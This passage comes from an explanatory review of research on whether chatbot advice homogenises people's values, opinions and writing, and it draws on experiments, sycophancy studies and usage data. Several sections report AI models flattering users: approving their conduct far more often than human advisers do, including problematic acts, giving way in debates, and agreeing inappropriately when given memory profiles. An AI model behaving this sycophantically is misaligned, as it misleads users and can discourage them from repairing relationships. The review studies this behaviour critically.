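The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so extra thinking time could explain some of the original shift. Because participants were advising strangers, the experiment can't show whether the shift would be larger or smaller for someone deciding about their own partner.

### What happened to the differences between people

Rahman and colleagues measured spread by calculating how far each participant's profile of scores on the four groups of values was from the average profile of the other participants in their group. If chatbots make people more alike, these distances should shrink.

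The researchers also split each profile into a direction and a strength. The direction describes which values rank above others and in what proportion, and the strength describes how sharply the person separates them. The table shows how spread changed in the three chatbot groups combined, relative to the control group. A negative number means people became more alike.

| Spread of | Straight after the chat | One task later |
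|---|---|---|
| Whole profiles | −0.127 (p = 0.27) | −0.346 (p < 0.001) |
| Direction only | +0.143 (p = 0.04) | −0.038 (p = 0.60) |
| Strength only | −0.075 (p = 0.45) | −0.255 (p = 0.004) |

Immediately after the chat, whole profiles were about 10% less spread out than expected from the control group's change, which could easily be chance. After one more task, the difference had grown to 27%. This came from less variation in the strength of the profiles, as the spread of their directions was only 5% lower, which could also be chance.

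In the job offer example, Ana began at 1 on the scale from partner to career and Ben at 3, so both put their partner first, Ana more strongly. If both end up at 2, they have become more alike, although neither has changed which value comes first. This is a limited form of convergence. People mostly fear that chatbots will leave everyone with the same priorities, and Rahman and colleagues found no sign of that.

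There are reasons to be careful even with the result for strength. About two fifths of the 27% comes from the control group, whose spread grew by 11.5% for no obvious reason. All three chatbots share that one comparison group of 50 people, so a fluke in it would affect all three results. The effect for Claude alone was not statistically significant. The timing is also odd, because the illustrative model predicts the most narrowing straight after the advice, before people drift back. But spread did fall in all three chatbot groups, the result held under six different definitions of spread, and no single participant was responsible for it.

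Geometry may explain part of the rise in directional spread straight after the chat, which would otherwise suggest that chatbots made people less alike. Suppose two people have personal focus scores of −0.1 and −0.9, so both lean towards social values. If each score rises by 0.4, they end at +0.3 and −0.5. The two people now lean in opposite directions, although the gap between their scores is unchanged. The chatbot groups did cross the middle in this way. The test for this rise is also only one of six in the table, so its p-value of 0.04 isn't very strong evidence.

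The chatbots gave different participants very similar replies, so varied replies do not explain these results. On a scale where 1 means identical content, replies from the same model to different participants had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for participants' own messages. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the replies were longer and all began by answering the same prewritten question. Even with such uniform replies and a common shift among participants, people's rankings of values did not detectably converge.

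### How much narrowing the experiment could have missed

Estimating a spread takes far more people than estimating an average. When comparing one chatbot with the control group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change in spread only if the change was at least 0.33 points, or about a quarter of the original spread. For differences in direction around the value circle, the change had to be at least 23 degrees, and the estimated change was 5 degrees.

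In the illustrative model, the standard deviation fell by 30% when everyone heard the same advice and by 6% when the advice mostly followed the user. The experiment was unlikely to detect a 6% fall.

It might well have missed the first too, because questionnaires are noisy. In a separate test on 100 people, about 76% of the variation in scores from one part of the questionnaire reflected stable differences between people. The rest was mostly noise, which a chatbot can't reduce. By a rough calculation, a true narrowing of 30% would then show up as only 22%. Even with perfect measurement, an experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect a 6% narrowing. "No detectable convergence" therefore accurately describes the result for directions, but a good deal of convergence could still have occurred.

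The control group raises another difficulty, because everyone in it who faced a given dilemma read the same AI text. If reading the same text makes people more alike, comparing the groups would hide that part of the effect. There is no sign that this happened, since the control group's spread grew, but a group that thought about the dilemma without any AI would have been a useful addition.

### Sixty-five policy proposals

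A much larger experiment measured opinions on policy, which are less general than values but easier to ask about. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics, such as tax reform, voting rules or how human-like chatbots should be. The topics contained 65 proposals, more than half of them about chatbots. Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and rated them again. The chatbot was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. A quarter of the participants served as a control group and talked to the same models about travel.

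The researchers told the models to keep their own names secret and gave them almost no other instructions. This makes the experiment a better test of ordinary chatbots than experiments that assign the model a side. Participants could also edit the suggested opening message, and they sent nearly seven messages on average.

Participants' opinions shifted, and 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants did, however, rate DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower ratings on most of these measures. So people who choose the chatbot they like best may still be influenced in much the same way as everyone else.

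People's opinions varied more after the conversations. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on questions about US politics and by 0.10 on questions about chatbots. The before-and-after rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so it's uncertain whether the chats made opinions more varied. A substantial narrowing seems unlikely, though, because the estimated effect was an increase.

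Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible for the rise, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone would strengthen the views they already hold. They didn't test this, and opinions also spread out when people change their minds in unrelated directions. If opinions start with an SD of 3 points, and each person then moves by a random amount with an SD of 0.8, the final SD is 3.1. Both starting figures are invented, but neither is extreme for a scale of this length. A rise of 0.1 could therefore occur even if the chatbots weren't sycophantic.

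### The same questions in a deliberative poll

The proposals came from four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then state their opinions again. Hewitt and colleagues use these polls as a standard for healthy influence because people who disagree about policy might still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

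The chatbots tended to shift average support for a proposal in the same direction as deliberation had. This held for both groups of questions, but not among people who had talked about travel. A common shift can therefore have a harmless cause. Perhaps deliberation and the chatbots both exposed people to considerations they hadn't thought of.

Organised discussions with other citizens appear to do more to make people alike than conversations with GPT-5. In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the gap between the parties was practically unchanged (+0.03).

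But nobody randomly assigned people to a poll or a chatbot. The polls took place in different years with different participants, and they included experts and printed materials, so the comparison is not only between human and artificial conversation partners. Organisers of deliberative polls also tend to regard the fall in disagreement as a success, which is reasonable when people have learned something about energy policy or met someone from the other party. It is less clearly a success for a choice like Ana's, where there may be no shared question for everyone to get right.

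### People who start far from the chatbot

Researchers can also look for convergence by checking whether people far from the chatbot's position move further than people close to it. They do in the illustrative model, where a one-point gap between two people shrinks to 1 − k points.

Frantzi and colleagues estimated something close to this in their voice experiment on feminism. In the control group, participants who began one point apart ended 1.02 points apart on average, which is almost no change. After a conversation with a chatbot that had no assigned stance, the gap was 0.12 points smaller, which would put k at roughly 0.1. The gap was 0.25 points smaller when the researchers told the chatbot to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.06 points smaller when they told it to hold that feminism had gone too far, though this last difference could be due to chance.

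These results suggest that an ordinary chatbot may narrow the spread of opinions somewhat. They don't establish this, because individuals also vary around the average pattern, and enough variation can leave the overall SD unchanged. They also cover opinions on only one subject, measured soon after one conversation. Even so, the lack of convergence in the other two experiments may not generalise.

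People with strong views don't always move towards the chatbot's position. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. The researchers' reading of the conversations suggests that moderates were easier to convince, while some people with more extreme views held to them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. If that is typical, a shared adviser could make moderates more alike without changing the views of people at the extremes.

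Hruschka and Appel (2026) got the opposite result in two experiments with 1,035 people. Their chatbots argued against each person's most polarised political views, and those views became less extreme. The design resembles the Hong Kong study's, and the result shows that a chatbot can narrow the range of opinions if somebody sets it up to.

An unprompted chatbot may be more likely to move towards the user's view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a chatbot, and the gap between their opinions and the chatbot's narrowed by 1.8 points more on a rating scale than it did for a control group that only read fixed statements. The participants' opinions moved by just 0.12 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so most of the change was in the chatbot's position. A chatbot that comes to agree with each user can do little to make users agree with one another.

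### Stories with borrowed plots

Researchers have found convergence more reliably in what people write with AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most people with access to GPT-4 asked for at least one idea.

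Separate readers rated the stories written with access to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful, where usefulness included whether a publisher might take up the story. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer.

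People often misreport the size of this effect, which was real but modest. According to Doshi and Hauser, scores among people who wrote alone ranged over 8.1 points, and the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe the similarity scores themselves as rising by 10.7% and 8.9%, which would be a far larger change.

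The likely cause is that writers stuck close to the ideas GPT-4 gave them. Stories written with access to one idea were 4.3 points more similar to an AI idea than stories written without access. The AI ideas were also much alike. When Wan and Kalman sent one of the original requests to GPT-4 thirty times, the resulting plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100.

They then tried to prevent the loss of variety by making the model's plots more varied. They had a model invent ten fictional authors, including a comedy lover called Carlos from the Caribbean, and generated 30 plots in each author's style. The average similarity between plots by different authors was 83. When people used these plots, their stories were about as varied as stories written without AI. Failing to find a loss of variety doesn't prove that there was none, but the result suggests that the loss comes from giving everyone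 the same help, and that help from AI needn't reduce variety.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that as more people used the same AI agent, their work improved individually but became less diverse as a group. Using more varied agents and breaking the interaction into smaller steps helped preserve diversity. Wan and Kalman also list earlier experiments in which AI assistance made consultants' solutions, advertisements and summaries of scientific abstracts more alike, so the pattern isn't limited to fiction.

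### Essays from India and America

The stories show people becoming more alike within a group. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) examines differences between two groups. In the experiment, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short English texts about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could insert one by pressing a key.

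The AI's suggestions tended to be Western even though nobody had asked for that. Common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas. Among people who received suggestions, AI supplied about 53% of the text in Indians' essays and 42% in Americans'. The essays became more alike within each country, and the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. With AI suggestions, some Indians described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

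A drawing at the start of the paper shows how this could happen without changing anyone's preferences. A man means to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan as his favourite celebrity. The assistant suggests Sylvester Stallone, and he accepts because he thinks Stallone is great too. His essay now resembles an American's, but there's no reason to think he likes Khan any less.

Agarwal and colleagues also gave everyone a short questionnaire on Schwartz values after the writing, and Indians and Americans differed significantly on eight of the ten values. This result can't show that the suggestions changed the essays but not the writers' values, because the researchers used the questionnaire only to confirm that the two nationalities differed, and they combined people who had used AI with people who hadn't.

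The word "values" can also describe what a text expresses. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) had 347 people in India and the United States write constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic discussion threads, and compared these with versions rewritten by a language model. The title refers to homogenisation in the comments, which matters in a public debate because readers might think the commenters shared the same values, but the rewriting needn't have changed what any of them cared about. News coverage often overlooks this difference. An article by Grimmett, a writer at the University of Southern California, begins by stating that chatbots are standardising how people "speak, write and think", but it covers the opinion article by Sourati and colleagues, not an experiment.

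### Why texts can converge when values do not

The simplest explanation is that a person can accept an assistant's sentence without accepting anything else. If thousands of people press a key to insert the assistant's words into their essays, those essays will share those words. A chatbot can't change how much Ana cares about her career that way. It has to get her to think differently, and she has thought the way she does for years. A person starting a story about an adventure on another planet probably has no such commitments, so they take the first decent plot they are offered.

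Convergence is also easier to detect in texts than in values. Similarity scores use everything in an essay, including its topic, phrasing and examples, and can detect changes as small as the one in the story experiment. A questionnaire with 19 answers gives a much cruder picture of someone's values. The results of the two kinds of experiment may therefore differ partly because researchers can detect smaller changes in texts.

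However, the advice that Rahman and colleagues' participants wrote after talking to a chatbot stayed as varied as the control group's, even though the chatbots gave different people very similar replies. The researchers had disabled pasting, and participants wrote the advice themselves. They did pick up words and ideas from the chatbot. The share of their vocabulary that appeared in their own chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the share that appeared in the same model's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. But the longest run of words they shared with their chatbot averaged fewer than two words, excluding common ones such as "the". Each person took something slightly different from the conversation and put it in their own way.

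The dilemmas may also have left less room for convergence than open-ended writing does, because people who answer the same detailed question already write about the same job, city and partner. On a simplified map of how the advice texts differed, the dilemma accounted for 81% of the variation, while which chatbot someone had used, if any, accounted for less than 1%.

As with the chatbots' own replies, varied wording doesn't prove that the advice varied. Rahman and colleagues did not score which side each piece of advice favoured, so the chatbots may have made the recommendations more alike while the wording stayed as diverse as before. Those recommendations are the closest thing in the experiment to a choice somebody might act on.

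## Evidence that chatbots adapt to their users

A chatbot that adopted each user's priorities (s = 1 in the illustrative model) could not make its users more alike, however closely they followed its advice. Real chatbots adapt to some extent. They approve of what users have done more readily than people do, and they make concessions when users argue with them. But approving of a person is different from adopting that person's values, and there is much less evidence that chatbots adopt their users' values.

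### How readily chatbots approve

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A language model classified each reply as approving or not approving of what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher, but this seems to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The rate counts only replies that clearly approved or clearly didn't. The median model had 885 of these, so most of its replies weren't clear either way.

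The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title. People who give advice in public may be blunter than a friend, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend could be smaller than the gap between a chatbot and these advisers.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the author to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases. This appears to conflict with the finding by Russo and colleagues that models followed the commenters when nearly all of them agreed. Part of the difference may be that a community verdict can stand even when many commenters disagree with it. Also, because the sample included only posts whose authors were judged to be in the wrong, any disagreement with the community counted as excessive approval.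 Testing posts whose authors the community had excused would show whether models are also sometimes too critical.

The models approved 47% of the time when users described problematic actions such as forging a supervisor's signature. A columnist's bluntness does not easily explain that result.

### What approval does to someone in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The approving version of this chatbot approved about as often as leading commercial models do.

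The table shows how far the approving replies moved people's average ratings, compared with the disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

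The effects were smaller in real conflicts, but still substantial for one conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying that the reply came from a human detectably changed people's judgments.

The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral comparison, so they can't show how much approval raised people's certainty and how much disapproval lowered it. Perhaps most people already thought they were right, and only the critical chatbot affected their certainty. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral reply would not have been a clean comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

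### Approval as a shared lean

Sycophancy can preserve differences in people's priorities while pushing everyone towards the view that they behaved well. Suppose Ana turned the job down without telling her partner about the offer, and Ema accepted hers without asking her partner. A chatbot that approves of both decisions leaves their priorities as different as before, but it also tells them both that they treated their partners acceptably.

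People's ratings of their own conduct could even converge. If three people rate their conduct at 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and a chatbot's approval moves each of them halfway to 7, they end at 5, 5.5 and 6. The average rises and the spread halves. The experiments compared averages, so they don't show whether this happened.

Self-approval could affect how people act on their values, although it is not itself a Schwartz value. Someone who cares about benevolence may not apologise if they see nothing to apologise for. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. That might also help explain why participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved towards personal values, even though each chatbot was answering the individual participant's own questions. It can't be the whole explanation,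 because those participants were advising strangers, not describing conduct of their own that the chatbot could praise.

A chatbot's approval could also push two people in a quarrel further apart. If Ana and her partner each describe the same argument to a chatbot, both may come away more certain that they are right and less willing to apologise. The experiments followed only one person in each conflict, so they could not detect this.

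### A debate in which the model gave way

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, researchers told GPT-4o to argue against each participant's view. Each of the 266 participants had one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Two groups debated their topic with the model for at least ten minutes, and a control group read a fixed statement opposing their view. After each debate, the researchers had the model rate its own position in light of the conversation.

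On average, the model started 3.5 points from the participant on a five-point scale and moved 1.2 points. In 44 of the 84 conversations with the standard chatbot, the gap closed mainly because the model moved, and in 22 it closed mainly because the participant did. On average, the model ended near neutral and did not change sides.

The model moved about a third of the way from its original position towards the participant's, which gives a rough estimate of 0.35 for s. A version that knew the participant's background and opinions moved about two fifths of the way. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

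The estimate may not apply to ordinary advice. The researchers started the model near the opposite end of the scale, so it had little room to move except towards the participant. They also assigned the position it argued for, and a model might shift less from a leaning it acquired in training.

Participants changed their ratings more than the small effect on them suggests. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.87 points in one direction or the other after they debated with the standard chatbot, but ratings in the control group also moved by 0.75 points.

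It isn't clear that the model changed its position for good reasons. It did so after 41% of the messages that used a logical argument and 40% of those that used a personal story or an emotional appeal. A chatbot that responds to a moving story as readily as to an argument may agree with Ema because of how she describes her situation.

### Agreeable conversations that still shift opinions

In their voice experiment, Frantzi and colleagues distinguished how GPT-4o treated the user from what it argued. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified a transcript as sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, including by softening disagreement until it had little force.

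By this definition, 98% of conversations were sycophantic when the chatbot had no assigned stance, and about 87% were when it had one. Yet the chatbot without a stance moved participants an average of 0.37 points on an 11-point scale towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. This shift in the average would be unexpected if the chatbot only repeated people's views back to them.

Frantzi and colleagues found that participants in sycophantic conversations felt the chatbot agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but that sycophancy was not associated with how participants' opinions changed. They conclude that sycophancy and opinion change are largely separate, and call the combination a "conversational poker face".

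Their evidence for this separation is weaker than it looks. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, so there were few non-sycophantic ones for comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on opinion runs from about −0.54 to +0.44 points, which includes effects larger than the shift produced by the chatbot without a stance. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, the researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random.

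Still, the experiment shows why an agreeable tone is poor evidence that a chatbot's advice adapts to the user. When the researchers told the model to argue that feminism has gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 92% of users who agreed with that view, but only 24% of those who disagreed. It also hedged or changed the subject more often than when it argued the other side. A chatbot could similarly praise Ana's loyalty and then spend the rest of the reply on her career.

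### How Claude responded to users' values

Most of these studies used conversations that the researchers had set up. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed 308,210 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025, chosen because they called for judgment as well as facts. To protect privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations, identified the values that the user and Claude expressed, and classified how Claude responded to the user's values.

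The published percentages add up to 64.3%, the share of conversations where the user showed a value. The table rescales them to total 100%.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 44% |
| Mild support | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 15% |
| Reframing | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 5% |

Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time but mirrored them less often. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20% of supportive conversations, 15% of those with reframing, and 1% of those with strong resistance. These figures probably understate how similar their values were, because the researchers used thousands of narrow labels and could count two closely related values as different.

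The high level of support is weak evidence about personal advice, because much of it concerned other tasks. Users expressed authenticity more often than any other value, and it came up most often in marketing, fiction and career materials. A chatbot that helps a user make a memo clearer counts as supporting that user's values. Strong resistance was rare and mostly occurred when users endorsed things like rule-breaking, often while trying to get harmful content.

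Reframing was disproportionately common in conversations about mental health and relationships. For example, Claude might respond with emotional validation when a user expressed a wish for self-improvement or physical attractiveness. Relationship advice also featured "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" unusually often. If Carla asks about loyalty and gets an answer about boundaries, the chatbot has introduced a priority she didn't raise. That may be what she needs, and the classification can't distinguish good advice from a bias toward particular values. But the pattern suggests that Claude adapted less in conversations about relationships than the overall figures imply.

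Huang and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that using Claude to judge Claude could introduce bias, and that they don't know whether Claude or the user raised a value first. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

### What memory adds to a question

Chatbots with a memory can adapt to a user before the user has said anything about their values in the current conversation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes sample instructions for one way to do this. The system finds the 20 stored memories most similar to the new question and gives them to the model with the question. In one version, the model is instructed to use memories where they help. In a more aggressive version, it is instructed to mention relevant memories explicitly and use them proactively.

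Ben and Ema could therefore type the same question about a job offer and the model would receive two different texts. Ema's wording might also affect which of her past concerns reach the model. If she mentions the salary, the system may retrieve her old conversations about work and miss the ones about her partner.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test how memory affects chatbots' advice. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then generated personal advice with and without this history. When the model received a memory profile summarising the user, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

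Some of these increases may have little to do with the individual user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable when given a synthetic conversation that didn't come from any of the participants.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics, then asked participants how well the explanations reflected their own views. The match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred the person's politics. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred this at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude for 45%. Reflecting a user's views is closer to adopting their values than flattery is, though this evidence concerns politics.

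In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of the wrong user had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

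Neither study recorded which values the advice favoured. A chatbot could agree more often that Ana's boss is unreasonable without giving her partner any more weight in its advice. Researchers could test for this by giving models the same dilemma with profiles of people who have different priorities and checking whether the recommendations differ. If they did, memory would be preserving some of the differences between users.

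### Training that rewards agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer to hear that they are right, and developers train models on those preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three collections of human ratings. One of them, Community Alignment, has annotators from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
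|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It was especially weak in Community Alignment, partly because so many pairs of replies there were equally agreeable. With ties excluded, annotators there still chose the more agreeable reply only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two collections. The gap between collections was larger for moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader considered invalid. For these claims, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

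Gathering ratings across countries might therefore reduce sycophancy. But the collections also differ in their instructions, their prompts and the models that wrote the replies, so those differences may explain the result instead. The researchers analysed the ratings but did not train a chatbot on them.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with another AI system as the judge. When an AI wrote the grading rules for values such as supportiveness, some of the rules rewarded agreement. The rule for social harmony favoured not correcting users even when they were factually wrong. Models trained on rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rules that played them down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values because they were likely to produce it. Still, the result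 suggests how companies that train for the same admirable qualities could end up with models that share a sycophantic tendency.

### Three ways to build in plurality

Developers could design chatbots to accommodate different values rather than rely on sycophancy to preserve them. A chatbot could present several reasonable views, let users choose the values it works from, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would.

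Presenting several views avoids favouring one side, but it doesn't necessarily preserve diversity. In the illustrative model, if every user gets a reply that gives equal weight to career and partner, the advice sits at 5 for everyone. With an uptake of 0.3, the five people's average stays at 5, but their SD still falls from 2.8 to 2.0, as it does with a slanted chatbot. In practice the narrowing might be smaller, because people can pick out the arguments they already like. They may also take a balanced reply as permission to do what they were already planning, as many did with the neutral replies that Cheng and colleagues tested.

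Letting users steer does more to preserve their differences. If Ana says her partner comes first and Ema says her career does, the chatbot can help each of them act on that. The results on user profiles show a possible drawback, since models with more information about a user also agreed with more claims they should have questioned. The increase was tiny for Claude 4.6 Opus, which suggests this drawback isn't inevitable. A chatbot could accept Ana's priorities and still tell her she has misjudged the rent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for factual correction or warranted disagreement.

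Steering also depends on users saying what they value. In the Claude conversations, users stated no explicit value 55% of the time. In those cases, a chatbot would have to infer their values or use its default, which could still favour some values over others.

Developers who want a model to match a population's answers must decide which population to match. Russo and colleagues' method brought models' verdicts much closer to those of Reddit commenters, but users in another country might want a different target. Ratings from several countries can provide a broader target only if training preserves the disagreement in them. If 60% of annotators prefer advice that favours the career and 40% prefer advice that favours the partner, a model trained to give the most popular answer will give Ana advice that favours the career every time.

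### Plural advice and useful advice

A person who asks what to do may not want three perspectives. It is hard to say how much less useful plural advice would be, because users' ratings are a poor measure of usefulness. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they were also about 13% more inclined to return to the approving chatbot. Yet more of them were willing to repair the relationship after disapproving replies.

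A developer relying on such ratings would probably overestimate the drawbacks of plural advice, since a fair account of several views will usually include one the user doesn't want to hear. Researchers could better compare plural replies with single recommendations by asking people months later how their decisions had turned out. None of the studies of sycophancy or memory described here did this.

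Conditional advice might avoid some of the trade-off. The chatbot could tell Ana that the job makes sense if she would regret staying more than the strain on her relationship, and that she should turn it down if the reverse is true. This gives her something to act on without choosing her priorities for her. It helps less if she doesn't yet know which she would regret more, which may be why she asked.

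## Records of real use

Records of real conversations show what people ask chatbots outside research studies, and how often. They leave little doubt that people seek personal advice from chatbots on a very large scale. They are much weaker evidence that this has made people's values more alike, because a transcript usually ends before the user has decided anything, and nobody knows what that user would have done without the chatbot.

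### Who uses which chatbot

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in July 2025 and sent it 18 billion messages a week. The number of people is somewhat too high because anyone with two accounts is counted twice. Weekly users reached 900 million in late February 2026, and CTV News has since reported OpenAI's announcement that it had passed a billion active users.

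OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT gets six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app, and that people spend four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. That would give ChatGPT 80% of the time people spend on such apps. But OpenAI gives the same four-to-one ratio for the next largest app alone, and both figures can be right only if that app accounts for nearly all the remaining time. The comparison presumably also leaves out assistants built into search engines and messaging services. ChatGPT is clearly the largest chatbot, but the 80% figure is a promotional claim and may be exaggerated.

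### What counts as advice

Chatterji and colleagues had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, dating from May 2024 to June 2025. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) searched about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, for people asking what they should do in their own lives.

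| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: asking | Any request for information or advice, including plain facts | 49% |
| ChatGPT: practical guidance | Tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, health and fitness | about 29% |
| ChatGPT: how-to advice | General advice on how to do things | 8.5% |
| ChatGPT: relationships and personal reflection | Personal conversations, counted as self-expression | 1.9% |
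| Claude: personal guidance | "Should I…?" and "What do I do about…?" | about 6% |

The share of use that counts as advice could range from 2% to 49%, depending on the definition. The highest figure includes factual questions, such as which president came after Lincoln. Anthropic's definition fits the job offer best because it excludes requests for facts and general opinions. None of OpenAI's categories matches it.

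Explicitly moral questions seem to be rare. Anthropic sorted the guidance conversations into nine domains. The four largest were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Ethics was a separate domain outside the top four, so it can't have exceeded 11% of guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations. But Anthropic put each conversation in only one domain, so if Ben asks whether it would be wrong to leave his partner behind, his conversation may well be counted under relationships.

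Other methods produce very different results. Zao-Sanders analysed online posts and articles and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues consider that sample unrepresentative, which seems right, because few people post about getting help with an email. But their own sample excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of having their messages used for training, and people may be especially likely to delete conversations or opt out when the subject is private.

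Automatic labels are also unreliable for personal talk. A separate study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its classifier was right only 35% of the time when it labelled a conversation as expressing something without asking for anything.

### A rough estimate

Suppose a billion people use ChatGPT each week, have three conversations each, and ask for personal guidance in 6% of them, the share found among Claude's users. That would be 180 million requests for guidance a week.

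The figure of three conversations is a guess, but a cautious one, since users sent an average of 26 messages a week in July 2025. Claude's rate may be too low for ChatGPT, because Claude's users do far more programming. About 0.7% of the Claude conversations were about relationships, compared with 1.9% for OpenAI's somewhat broader category. An estimate of 100 million or 500 million would be about as defensible.

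The number is probably growing. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mostly because existing users changed how they used it. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages kept falling through December 2025.

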